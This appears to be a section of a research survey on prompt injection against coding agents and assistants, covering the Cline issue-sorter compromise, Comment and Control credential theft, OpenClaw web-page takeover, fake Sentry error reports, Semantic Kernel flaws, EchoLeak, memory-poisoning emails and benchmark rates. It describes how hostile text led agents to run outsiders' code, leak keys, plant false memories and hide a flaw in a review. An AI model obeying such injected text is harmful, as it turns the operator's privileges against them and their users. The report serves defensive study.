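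Agents read the instruction in the output of a routine test run, and they would have carried out any deletion with the privileges of the developer who had asked for the tests. The package was authentic, so checking its authenticity would not have helped. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Protestware for coding agents* that a user found the instruction in an automatic update two days after the release and opened a public issue about it. The maintainer, who regards generative AI as unethical, did not hide the policy entirely. The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, and the user guide now has a section on how the mechanism works.

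According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The institute does not name those agents or say whether anyone lost files, so its claim about them deserves some caution.

The same product that refused the jqwik instruction ran the Friendly Fire program, probably because the jqwik maintainer's instruction was blunt and unrelated to running tests, whereas the Friendly Fire request was for something a security review might well include. This fits the argument by Ye and colleagues that models often refuse an injection because they recognise a familiar kind of attack.

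Like any dependency author, the jqwik maintainer could have deleted files without an agent's help. Writing to the agents instead put only their users at risk, which was apparently what the maintainer intended.

### Flaws that bypass the model

Coding agents also have flaws that let the tool run content from a repository or plugin without the model reading anything. In September, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw of the same name that let the owner of a plugin's repository replace reviewed code with other code in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Microsoft had not yet done so and Google did not intend to.

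These flaws also let an outsider's code run on the operator's machine, but they are ordinary software bugs. A model that resisted every injection would not help, because the code runs without any decision by the model. A vendor can fix such a bug completely with a software update, which stops the attack on every machine that installs it, whereas a better model only lowers the odds that an injection succeeds.

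Some cases involve both. The Copilot attack began with an injection, but Microsoft could fix it because part of the flaw was in the harness, which had let the model change its own permissions. In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code chose to run the setup step without seeing the command that did the damage. Training the model to be more suspicious of text might not have helped much, because it had read only ordinary setup instructions.

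### The operator chose the task, and an outsider chose the command

In each of the four demonstrations the operator made a legitimate request, and the agent was still working on that request when it ran something the operator had not chosen:

| Case | What the operator wanted | What the outsider's text led the agent to run |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Help with a source file | A program of the outsider's choice, after turning off approval |
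| OpenHands | To load a web page | A program that gave the outsider remote control |
| 0DIN | To get a project running | A setup step that opened a command line for the outsider |
| Friendly Fire | A security review of a library | The outsider's program |

Login checks would have passed in all four cases. In each, the authority mismatch that Wang and colleagues describe led to a program running.

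Chu found the same root cause throughout the published research on attacks through agents' tools. That survey left out most vendor advisories and security-conference talks and stopped in April 2026, so these cases are mostly new evidence for the pattern. Researchers choose which cases to publish, though, and seldom write up failed attempts. The four successes therefore show that the chain is possible in several products, but they are almost no evidence of how often a typical attempt works.

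Of the four, only the Copilot flaw is known to have led to a patch. In that case, the injection defeated a specific control that Microsoft had promised its users. In the others, the agent used powers that the operator had given it, so the vendor had nothing as obvious to fix. Operators could wait indefinitely for a software update and would do better to change what the agent can reach.

Choosing more cautious tasks would not have been enough either. Asking for a security review before using a stranger's library is already cautious, and in Friendly Fire that request let the stranger's program run.

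## What happened when agents in build pipelines read text from strangers?

A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and publishes software when something changes in a repository. Many projects now include an agent in theirs to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. A stranger can start an agent in a build pipeline, whereas a developer who asks Claude Code to review a library starts the agent personally.

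### Strangers can start the agent

GitHub, where many projects host their code, lets maintainers define automated jobs called workflows. A workflow can start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open either. The workflow puts the stranger's text into the agent's input, and the agent starts work with no operator present.

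OpenClaw's logins and pairing codes at least stop strangers from giving it tasks. An agent that answers every new issue lacks even that protection, because its job is to respond to strangers.

The job may also hold credentials, such as a token for changing the repository or publishing the software. An outsider who gets a publishing token can distribute malicious code to everyone who installs the program.

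These agents are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's component for running Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 to Google's for Gemini CLI. Not all of these workflows let strangers start the agent, since maintainers can require approval for each run.

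### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had passed five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The workflow also copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt.

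The maintainers had limited this job. It could read the repository but not change the code, and it had none of the tokens for publishing Cline. However, it shared a store of saved build files with another job, which had those tokens and published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who could run code in the sorting job could tamper with the saved files and get code running in the nightly job. The nightly job's tokens could also publish the main version of Cline, so an attack on an agent that sorted bug reports could reach the computers of Cline's users.

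In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw in late December. He tested the injection on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt. He then reported it to Cline privately and tried several more times to reach the company, but Cline did not act until he published.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
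| 28 January (UTC) | An unknown account opens an issue on Cline's repository with an injection in the title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan tells Cline |
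| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool without authorisation |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes version 2.4.0 and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

The exposed token for the npm package registry was still active on 11 February because Cline had deleted the wrong one while replacing its credentials. Cline had checked its work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. Somebody used the exposed token on 17 February.

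The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only by an added install step that put OpenClaw on the user's machine.

### What is proven about the attacker's route

Two parts of the story are well established. Cline confirms that someone published version 2.3.0 with the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. The injection of 28 January did appear on Cline's repository, as Michael Bargury (2026) showed in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* by recovering the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity.

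The injection's role in the compromise is an inference. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker obtained the token. Khan called the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the injection.

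The circumstantial evidence is strong, though. The nightly job began to fail three days after the injection, and the failures matched the traces of a public tool that Khan had written for this kind of tampering. A week after the failures ended, someone claimed to hold working credentials. Claude had also followed a very similar injection in Khan's tests. No other published explanation fits the evidence as well, so the attacker very probably got in through the injection.

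Bargury found that the attacker's issue title copied wording from Khan's test repository, which had been public. The attacker used that title twelve days before Khan's post, so the post did not give the attacker the idea. Cline had received the private report almost four weeks before the attack, so a quick response would have closed this route in time.

Nobody has identified the attacker. Bargury thinks it was probably someone hunting for bugs, because the same account had just probed a repository that another company set up for security testing, and the added software was not malware.

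### How many machines were affected?

The commonly cited figure of 4,000 is a count of downloads, not machines. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reported about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. A security company's report listed by the AI Incident Database puts the tool's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 every eight hours. The downloads therefore look like ordinary demand, some of which would have come from automated systems and repeat installs. The number of people who ended up with OpenClaw is unknown and probably lower than 4,000. Microsoft's threat researchers reported a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

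Likhith of the security company StepSecurity considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because its gateway runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine. But Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the added step did not set up or start the gateway. Anyone who installed the bad version had an unwanted program on disk, but it did not run unless something else started it.

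Cline's official advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026, GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7), rates the severity "low". That is fair for what users received, and the code editor extensions that most of Cline's users rely on were never affected. Bargury objects that the severity "is as high as it gets", which is also fair because the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords.

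### What Cline repaired

Cline removed the sorting agent, stopped its release jobs from using saved build files, and eventually revoked the right token. It also says npm releases now rely on proof of identity from GitHub's build service instead of a stored token.

According to Likhith, Cline's earlier official releases had already worked this way. StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because it lacked that proof. If Likhith is right, Cline had a safe way to publish but had left the old method enabled. Plate advises maintainers to disable publishing with traditional tokens.

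Cline removed the agent and the access an attacker could gain through it, which was the quickest way to be sure that the attack would not work again. None of these repairs made Claude harder to fool with injected instructions.

Cline could have known about the danger, because the security company Aikido had described the same kind of misconfiguration on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline added its agent. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports Aikido's finding that tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others regularly put untrusted text into build workflows.

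### Comment and Control

Cline had given an issue sorter a command line, but in April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from three large vendors had similar problems. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on all three, two of which Guan developed with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. In each attack, text on GitHub led the agent to reveal credentials through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server.

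| Agent | What the attacker had to do | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Open a pull request | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | Blocked one program and added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Open an issue and comment on it | A Gemini key, posted in public | Added protective wording to the system prompt |
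| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Open an issue that a maintainer then assigned to Copilot | Four credentials | Called it a known limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it |

These are demonstrations, and default settings would have prevented some of them. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Some projects override this so that an agent can review outside contributions, which leaves them exposed.

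The attack on Copilot was the only one of the three that needed a person's help. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but could not see the hostile part because GitHub doesn't display certain comments that remain in the text sent to an agent. Even a maintainer who read the visible issue carefully could therefore start the attack.

GitHub had also given Copilot protections outside the model, including a network firewall and a scanner for leaked secrets. Guan got past all of them, so protections outside the model can have gaps too. GitHub first closed Guan's report because it could not reproduce the problem.

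### The vendors' own repositories

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented further flaws at the Black Hat security conference in the United States. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged took secrets from the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were running their own agents in default configurations. The companies that built the agents were exposed too, so customer carelessness is a poor explanation for the problem.

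Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes an attack that starts with a single untrusted GitHub issue. Against Claude Code, it ran code on Anthropic's build machine, where an attacker could read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches and eventually registered the flaw in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-54316. SC Media mentions a later flaw that let data out of Claude Code. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, the data left through a domain that the agent was allowed to contact.

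Gemini CLI ran an outsider's code before its sandbox started, so the sandbox gave no protection against it. An attacker could have stolen credentials and perhaps then tampered with software that Google releases. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. PointGuard AI lists CVE-2026-12537, which is probably the number for this flaw.

AGENTS.md is a file where a project keeps standing instructions for coding agents. OpenAI's workflow ran Codex in several stages, and an outsider's instructions could get into the file during one stage and direct the agent in the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

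PointGuard AI notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings came out. Meged's results show that real pipelines were open to attack. The only confirmed harm in these cases was to Cline's users, who received software that an outsider had published.

### Did the vendors' changes fix the problem?

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 but told Guan that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company reasoned similarly when it declined to treat auto mode as a security boundary. The warning is honest but awkward for a product meant to check proposed code for security problems, often from people the maintainers don't know. It also helps only those who read the documentation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that after Comment and Control, none of the three companies published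 an advisory or a catalogue number (Microsoft owns GitHub). People running older versions had no obvious way to learn of the risk. Anthropic did better with the August flaw, which it registered.

Anthropic's April patch blocked one program that the attack had used. Guan argues that an attacker could switch to another program, and that Anthropic should have permitted only the tools a reviewer needs. Google changed the wording of Gemini's prompt in April, which was a weaker fix still. Guan points out in an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Gemini kept the same tools as before.

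Google later went further and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, accepting that some existing pipelines would stop working until their owners adjusted them. An agent can ask whether to trust a folder when a user is present, but nobody is there to answer in a pipeline, so the software has to trust or distrust the folder by default. A safer default also protects maintainers who have never heard of prompt injection.

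OpenAI's change to its documentation addresses a weakness that other vendors share. Isbarov and colleagues ran real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories and tested whether a pull request could bring its own instruction file with it. It could. The agent's software loaded the file as though the project's owner had written it, before anyone had accepted the contribution. They tested nine models:

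- Seven followed both of the attacks that arrived in an instruction file.
- Four of those seven had resisted every attack placed in the text of an issue or pull request.
- Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds.

Training a model to distrust pull requests is therefore of limited use if the harness presents part of a pull request as the operator's own instructions. The model matters too, since two models resisted. But each attack was run only five times, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

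One of these attacks got a security flaw in a pull request past Claude's review, without stealing anything. The attacker used the pull request's instruction file to tell the reviewer that a different team handled such matters. Claude didn't mention the flaw, though it had caught it when the file was absent. A project that relied on that review could have merged the flaw and shipped it to its users.

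Calling AGENTS.md untrusted warns maintainers of the danger but leaves them to act on it. OpenAI fixed its own workflow by separating the stages, and anyone with a similar workflow would have to do the same. Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment also limits what an attacker can steal, but it would not have improved Claude's review.

Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences on nine of their attacks and five ordinary review jobs. Reviewing contributions only from a list of trusted authors was the only measure that stopped all nine attacks on its own. It largely restores the trusted-operator assumption, but it refuses the service to strangers, who may be the reason the project wanted an automatic reviewer. They also tested a combination that still served everyone, which removed the stored repository token, restricted the agent's tools and stripped out the instruction files. Two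 attacks still succeeded, and one of the five ordinary jobs no longer worked.

### How often do strangers try?

These demonstrations don't show how often strangers try such attacks. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for real attempts by scanning 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people cannot see but agents receive. The items were mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. After checking the candidates by hand, they found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

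That is rare, which should somewhat reassure the maintainers of a small project. But the attackers were selective. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, most often an issue sorter, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attacker named the agent's tools or output fields, so they had evidently studied the workflow first. One target was the agent that labels issues for OpenAI's Codex, which *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) had used as its example of a vulnerable design.

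Credential theft was the most common aim, with 19 attempts. Other people sought favours from the agent. The owner of a small Discord game has an agent build features that players ask for, and one user requested a new command that would secretly give them a million points.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed the hidden comments before the model read the text, none of the attacks succeeded. Removing such comments takes little effort and loses little that a human reader would miss.

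It would not have helped Cline, however, because the attacker put the injection in the issue's title, where it was visible. For the same reason, the census would not have included that attempt, so its 43 attacks are a minimum.

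## What happened when agents read web pages, messages and tool outputs?

Agents can encounter strangers' text outside code repositories. Personal assistants read web pages, chat messages and email, and coding agents also consult services that collect text from the public. Security researchers have found weaknesses in all of these channels, though some of the resulting attacks ran no code.

### A web page that took control of OpenClaw

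On 3 February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer published an attack on OpenClaw, an assistant whose maintainers trust everyone allowed to message it. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) put an injection in a web page and had a user ask OpenClaw to summarize the page. OpenClaw downloaded a script from the researchers' server and ran it. The command ran without approval or a sandbox because OpenClaw's defaults required neither.

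The script let the researchers keep controlling the assistant after the conversation ended, without logging in to it. It added their instructions to a file of standing tasks, which OpenClaw copies into the model's system prompt in every new session and by default works through every 30 minutes. From then on, the assistant regularly visited the researchers' server and carried out whatever instructions it found there. In one task, it sent them the owner's access keys and messaging tokens, which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file.

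McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw's label for untrusted text covered only certain sources, and that an injection could get around it.

HiddenLayer doesn't name the model it used or give a success rate, and other people's results are mixed. *OpenClaw or Open Door* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at another security company, Zenity, also gained lasting control of OpenClaw through an injection, without exploiting a software flaw. But IronCore Labs' *Prompt Laundering* reports that the published attacks on OpenClaw were quite difficult to reproduce and that direct attempts by email failed. The attack is clearly possible, but it may take more skill or luck than the demonstrations suggest. MITRE, which records HiddenLayer's case as AML.CS0051, rates indirect prompt injection against OpenClaw as "demonstrated" rather than "realized".

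McCauley and colleagues don't describe a patch for the attack. They recommend asking the user before tools run and adding a hard barrier that stops the agent from editing its own instruction files. MITRE also recommends restricting an agent's tools when the agent handles untrusted data.

### Chat messages without a warning label

The security company Imperva reports in *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* that when somebody shared an item in a chat, such as a location, OpenClaw sent the item's text to the model mixed in with the ordinary message. The text lacked the label that OpenClaw puts on web pages, so the model had to detect any injection on its own. Because OpenClaw keeps a memory by default, a successful injection could also have lasting effects.

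The sender would usually be someone the owner has approved, but a friend who forwards a shared item could pass on a stranger's text without noticing anything odd.

### Error reports that anyone could send

The service Sentry collects error reports from running software so that developers can find out what went wrong. Many reports come from the browsers of a website's visitors, so the website has to make its reporting address public. Anyone who finds the address can send a report, including a false one, without using the software.

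Tenet Security, in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), showed that an outsider can use a fake bug report to give instructions to a coding agent. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, when a developer asks the agent to fix the reported error, it runs the outsider's code with the developer's privileges. Tenet used a harmless test package as the code. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows, on macOS and in cloud build pipelines.

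Tenet also tested the attack outside the laboratory. It found 2,388 organisations with exposed reporting addresses, and agents at more than 100 companies ran its test package, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. One was a technology company among the hundred largest in the United States. This is better evidence of practical danger than most demonstrations, since Tenet did not choose the settings or the tasks. The two numbers don't give a success rate, because some of the 2,388 organisations may have had no agent reading their error reports and others may have had several. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that it is unclear whether anyone has used the technique in a real attack.

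The Next Web reports that the agents ran the code even when they had instructions to ignore it. Security software on the developers' machines also missed the attack. Developers' agents install packages all the time, and Tenet's explanation, quoted by Hackread, is that "every action in the chain is authorized".

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a content filter. But CPO Magazine reports that Sentry believed its platform could not fix the root cause. That view is reasonable. Programs fail in unpredictable ways, so an error report must be able to contain almost any text, and Sentry doesn't control what a customer's agent does after reading one. A filter can catch wording that Sentry has seen before, but an attacker can write something new. The customer is better placed to limit the damage by restricting what the agent can run and access.

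Tenet followed up in August with a technique it calls Ghostjacking. Coker (2026) writes in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that the technique also relies on false reports, and that Tenet considers half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. Tenet offers a tool against the Sentry attack, so it has some commercial interest in large estimates. Even so, Ghostjacking is a reason not to rely on a firewall alone, because an agent may already have permission to cross it.

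### When a framework trusts the model's choices

Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies ready-made parts of the harness, including the code that turns a model's tool request into a function call. A security flaw in that code can affect many different agents.

In May 2026 Microsoft described two critical flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework. In both cases, the framework treated a value as safe because it came from the model.

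CVE-2026-26030 concerned a search feature in Semantic Kernel. Microsoft's researchers illustrated it with an agent that finds hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search function with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel pasted this value into a line of Python code that filtered the list of hotels, and ran it. If an injection led the model to supply code instead of a city, the framework could run that code too. SQL injection is similar, except that here the outsider's text passes through a language model before it reaches the vulnerable code.

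Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and blocked a list of risky terms, but the researchers got past the list and opened the calculator on the agent's machine. The flaw affected agents that used a version of the Python package earlier than 1.39.4 and ran the search feature on the framework's in-memory store with default settings. The fixed version allows only certain safe operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and checks which functions the filter can call. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly replaced their list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted ones.

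CVE-2026-25592 let an outsider get around a sandbox without breaking it. Semantic Kernel could run Python code in a cloud sandbox, and a helper function copied files from there to the machine hosting the agent. In the .NET edition, the developers had accidentally offered this function to the model as a tool. The model could choose where on the host to save the file, and the framework didn't check the location. A model following injected instructions could therefore create a program in the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose programs Windows runs automatically when the user signs in.

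Versions of the .NET edition before 1.71.0 had this flaw. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on file locations for developers who call it themselves. A related function could copy files from the host into the sandbox, and a model following injected instructions could have used it to take private keys. This second flaw affected both the Python and .NET editions, and Microsoft added protections that developers can turn on.

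The researchers gave the hotel agent its hostile prompt directly. A stranger would first have to get an injection to the model, for example through a web page or an email, and the model would have to follow it. Microsoft still advises developers to treat every value the model can influence as if an attacker had chosen it. That seems right, because the framework cannot detect which values an outsider influenced.

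Developers can't reliably separate instructions from data in what a model reads, but they can in what it produces. A framework can treat the city in a hotel search only as text to compare with other text, as a parameterised query does for a database. Microsoft's update therefore closes these routes even if the model remains just as vulnerable to prompt injection. The update can't show whether anyone used them earlier, so Microsoft also tells operators to look for unexpected programs that the agent started before the update.

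### EchoLeak: a data leak without code

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An outsider only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't need to click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and produce an answer that sent private information to the outsider's server.

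Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had affected none of them.

Copilot searched documents it had permission to search, for an employee who had permission to read them. No outsider's program ran on the employee's computer or Microsoft's servers, so the information would have leaked even if the employee had used a separate, freshly wiped laptop for every question.

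### An email that changes what the agent remembers

Many personal agents keep notes about their owners across conversations. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could add false information to those notes. They placed the email among ordinary ones in an inbox, which an agent then read either at the user's request or during a scheduled check.

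An attack counted as a success only if it met all of these conditions:

- The agent saved the false memory.
- Its reply gave the user no sign that anything had happened.
- The memory changed what the agent did in a later session, when the email was no longer in its input.

The results depended heavily on how closely the user was watching:

| Agent and model | Scheduled check | User asked for the check | User also asked what the agent had done |
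|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking the agent to report its actions is an easy precaution that exposed nearly every attack on OpenClaw, but it did not prevent most of them. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the reply and then correct the notes. The precaution is also unavailable during a scheduled check, because no user is present to ask for a report.

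These rates are for a capable attacker, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write the emails. The five kinds of handwritten attack they tried never succeeded against either model in the table. They also kept only the 108 of 200 test cases in which the false memory changed OpenClaw's behaviour when they inserted it directly, so an arbitrary falsehood would probably matter less often. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* describes a separate test through an ordinary Google mailbox, in which the email passed the spam filters and the agent saved the planted instructions in more than half of cases.

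In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found that outside text rarely gets Claude Code or Codex to overwrite the files where these agents keep instructions and preferences, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But Gadgil and colleagues made only exploratory attempts, and simple attempts failed for Zhang's team too. The two teams also studied different kinds of memory, and coding agents may protect their instruction files more closely than an assistant protects its notes.

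Gadgil and colleagues focused on what happens once hostile text is already in the files. The text could influence the agent both immediately and in later sessions, at rates that varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal. Hostile text can also get into the files without an injection, because people share instruction files for coding agents in public repositories, and anyone who copies one adopts every instruction in it.

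Text saved in an agent's memory can be more dangerous than the email it came from because the agent may lose track of the source. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, third-party add-ons and its owner's commands in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. A week later, a stranger's claim about the owner's bank details could look just like something the owner had said.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes checking memories both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. These checks made the paper's own attack succeed far less often while keeping the agent useful. They might work less well against the emails Zhang and colleagues used, since a detector that screened those emails for injections missed about 92% of them.

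### Running code and misusing a service

In some of these attacks, an outsider's program runs on a machine with the agent's privileges, and a sandbox can confine it. In others, the agent serves the outsider's purposes by using an account or service that the operator connected to it. Isolating the machine doesn't prevent this, because the service receives a valid login and an ordinary request, and the attack doesn't require escaping the sandbox.

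| Case | Who could write the text | Did an outsider's code run? | Would isolating the agent's machine help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw web page | The owner of any page the agent reads | Yes | Yes, by confining the script |
| Sentry | Anyone who found the reporting address | Yes | Yes, by confining the package |
| Semantic Kernel search | Anyone whose text reached the model | Yes | Yes, by confining the code |
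| Semantic Kernel file copying | Anyone whose text reached the model | Yes, at the next sign-in | Only if the isolation covered the host, since a tool carried the file out of the sandbox |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email the employee | No | No |
| False memory | Anyone who could email the user | No | No |

In one attack, HiddenLayer's researchers ran code on the OpenClaw machine and used it to take the owner's keys and tokens. An attacker who had these could use the owner's services from another machine, even after the owner wiped the original one. Isolation would have helped against the theft only if the code couldn't reach the keys.

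An operator who wants an agent to read email and send replies has to connect it to some services and decide what it may do with each one. That decision can go out of date. The Next Web reports a study by the security company PromptArmor of connectors, the links that let ChatGPT and Claude use services such as Gmail and Slack. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 changed within six weeks, and vendors added 1,686 new tools to existing connectors. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data, which none of the original eight could do. An operator who checked the connector before the change therefore approved a much less dangerous agent than the one now running.

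## How often do injections succeed, and what follows over many readings?

An operator who wants to know how risky it is to let an agent read outside text needs to estimate exposure, obedience and harm. Exposure is how often the agent meets hostile text. Obedience is how often it does what that text asks, and harm is how often obeying costs the operator something that matters. Multiplied together, they give the risk each time the agent reads something:

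chance of harm per reading = exposure × obedience × harm

Most published figures measure obedience, the easiest of these to test in a laboratory. Testers show the agent hostile text every time, so exposure is 100%, and count how often the attack works (the attack success rate). A benchmark in which two-thirds of attacks succeed therefore doesn't mean two-thirds of bug reports will take over an agent.

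### What the benchmarks found

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how three coding agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, handle malicious requests in GitHub issues. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* describes the design. Singh and colleagues turned six ordinary issues from two Python projects into 696 hostile variants, which combined four kinds of unsafe action with six ways of delivering the request. They ran every variant on six pairings of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs (66.5%).

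The injections' success rate depended heavily on what the issue asked for. According to *IssueTrojanBench*, agents installed a disguised package in 96.6% of the relevant runs and weakened their own security settings in 84.7%, but they used up the machine's resources in only 24.9%. The rate also varied by model, from 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex to 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the 1,400 runs where an attack failed, the model either refused outright or distrusted the source. The software around the model stopped none of these attacks. This is less surprising given that the agents ran in autonomous mode, but many people use them that way.

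The 66.5% figure is a poor guide to bug reports in general. All 696 variants come from six issues, so they are much less informative than 696 separate attacks would be. Promptfoo also points out that Singh and colleagues used only one wording of the developer's request.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 longer jobs, such as debugging or deploying software. They planted 56 kinds of attack in places where an agent would look while working, including file names, configuration files and terminal output. Across 26,220 attacked runs without defences, the average success rate was 19.6% according to an AI judge that read a record of each run, and 15.4% according to software that looked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file.

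Injections succeeded in 3.2% to 41.9% of runs, depending on the model. More capable models were not reliably safer: GPT-5 followed the injected instructions in 26.3% of runs, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 also finished the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would seldom have noticed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

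### Why the rates cannot be ranked

No two of these tests use the same combination of task, harness, attack and scoring, and all four affect the result. The difference between 66.5% and 19.6% therefore doesn't show that one set of agents is three times as vulnerable as the other.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) varied the task and the agent while testing text planted in repositories. With the plainest version of each request, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

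| Task | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Add a feature | 10.0% | 17.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.4 obeyed injected instructions in about half of the runs when it ran tests in Codex, but in fewer than one in eight when it did the same job in OpenCode, another coding agent. In Codex, it obeyed a tenth as often when fixing a bug as when running tests. When users asked it to prepare an environment in Codex, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time if the request was terse and 37.5% if it was vague and full of typos.

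Nguyen and colleagues also found that the harness has a large effect on whether attacks succeed. Their main tests used a simple harness that lets the model type one command at a time. They took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, where only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The same attacks are therefore likely to succeed less often in commercial coding agents than in the main tests.

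The scoring method can change how the models rank. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5.4 obeyed injections in 12.6% of runs when scored by the AI judge and 19.6% when scored by software checks. For most other models, the judge's figure was the higher one.

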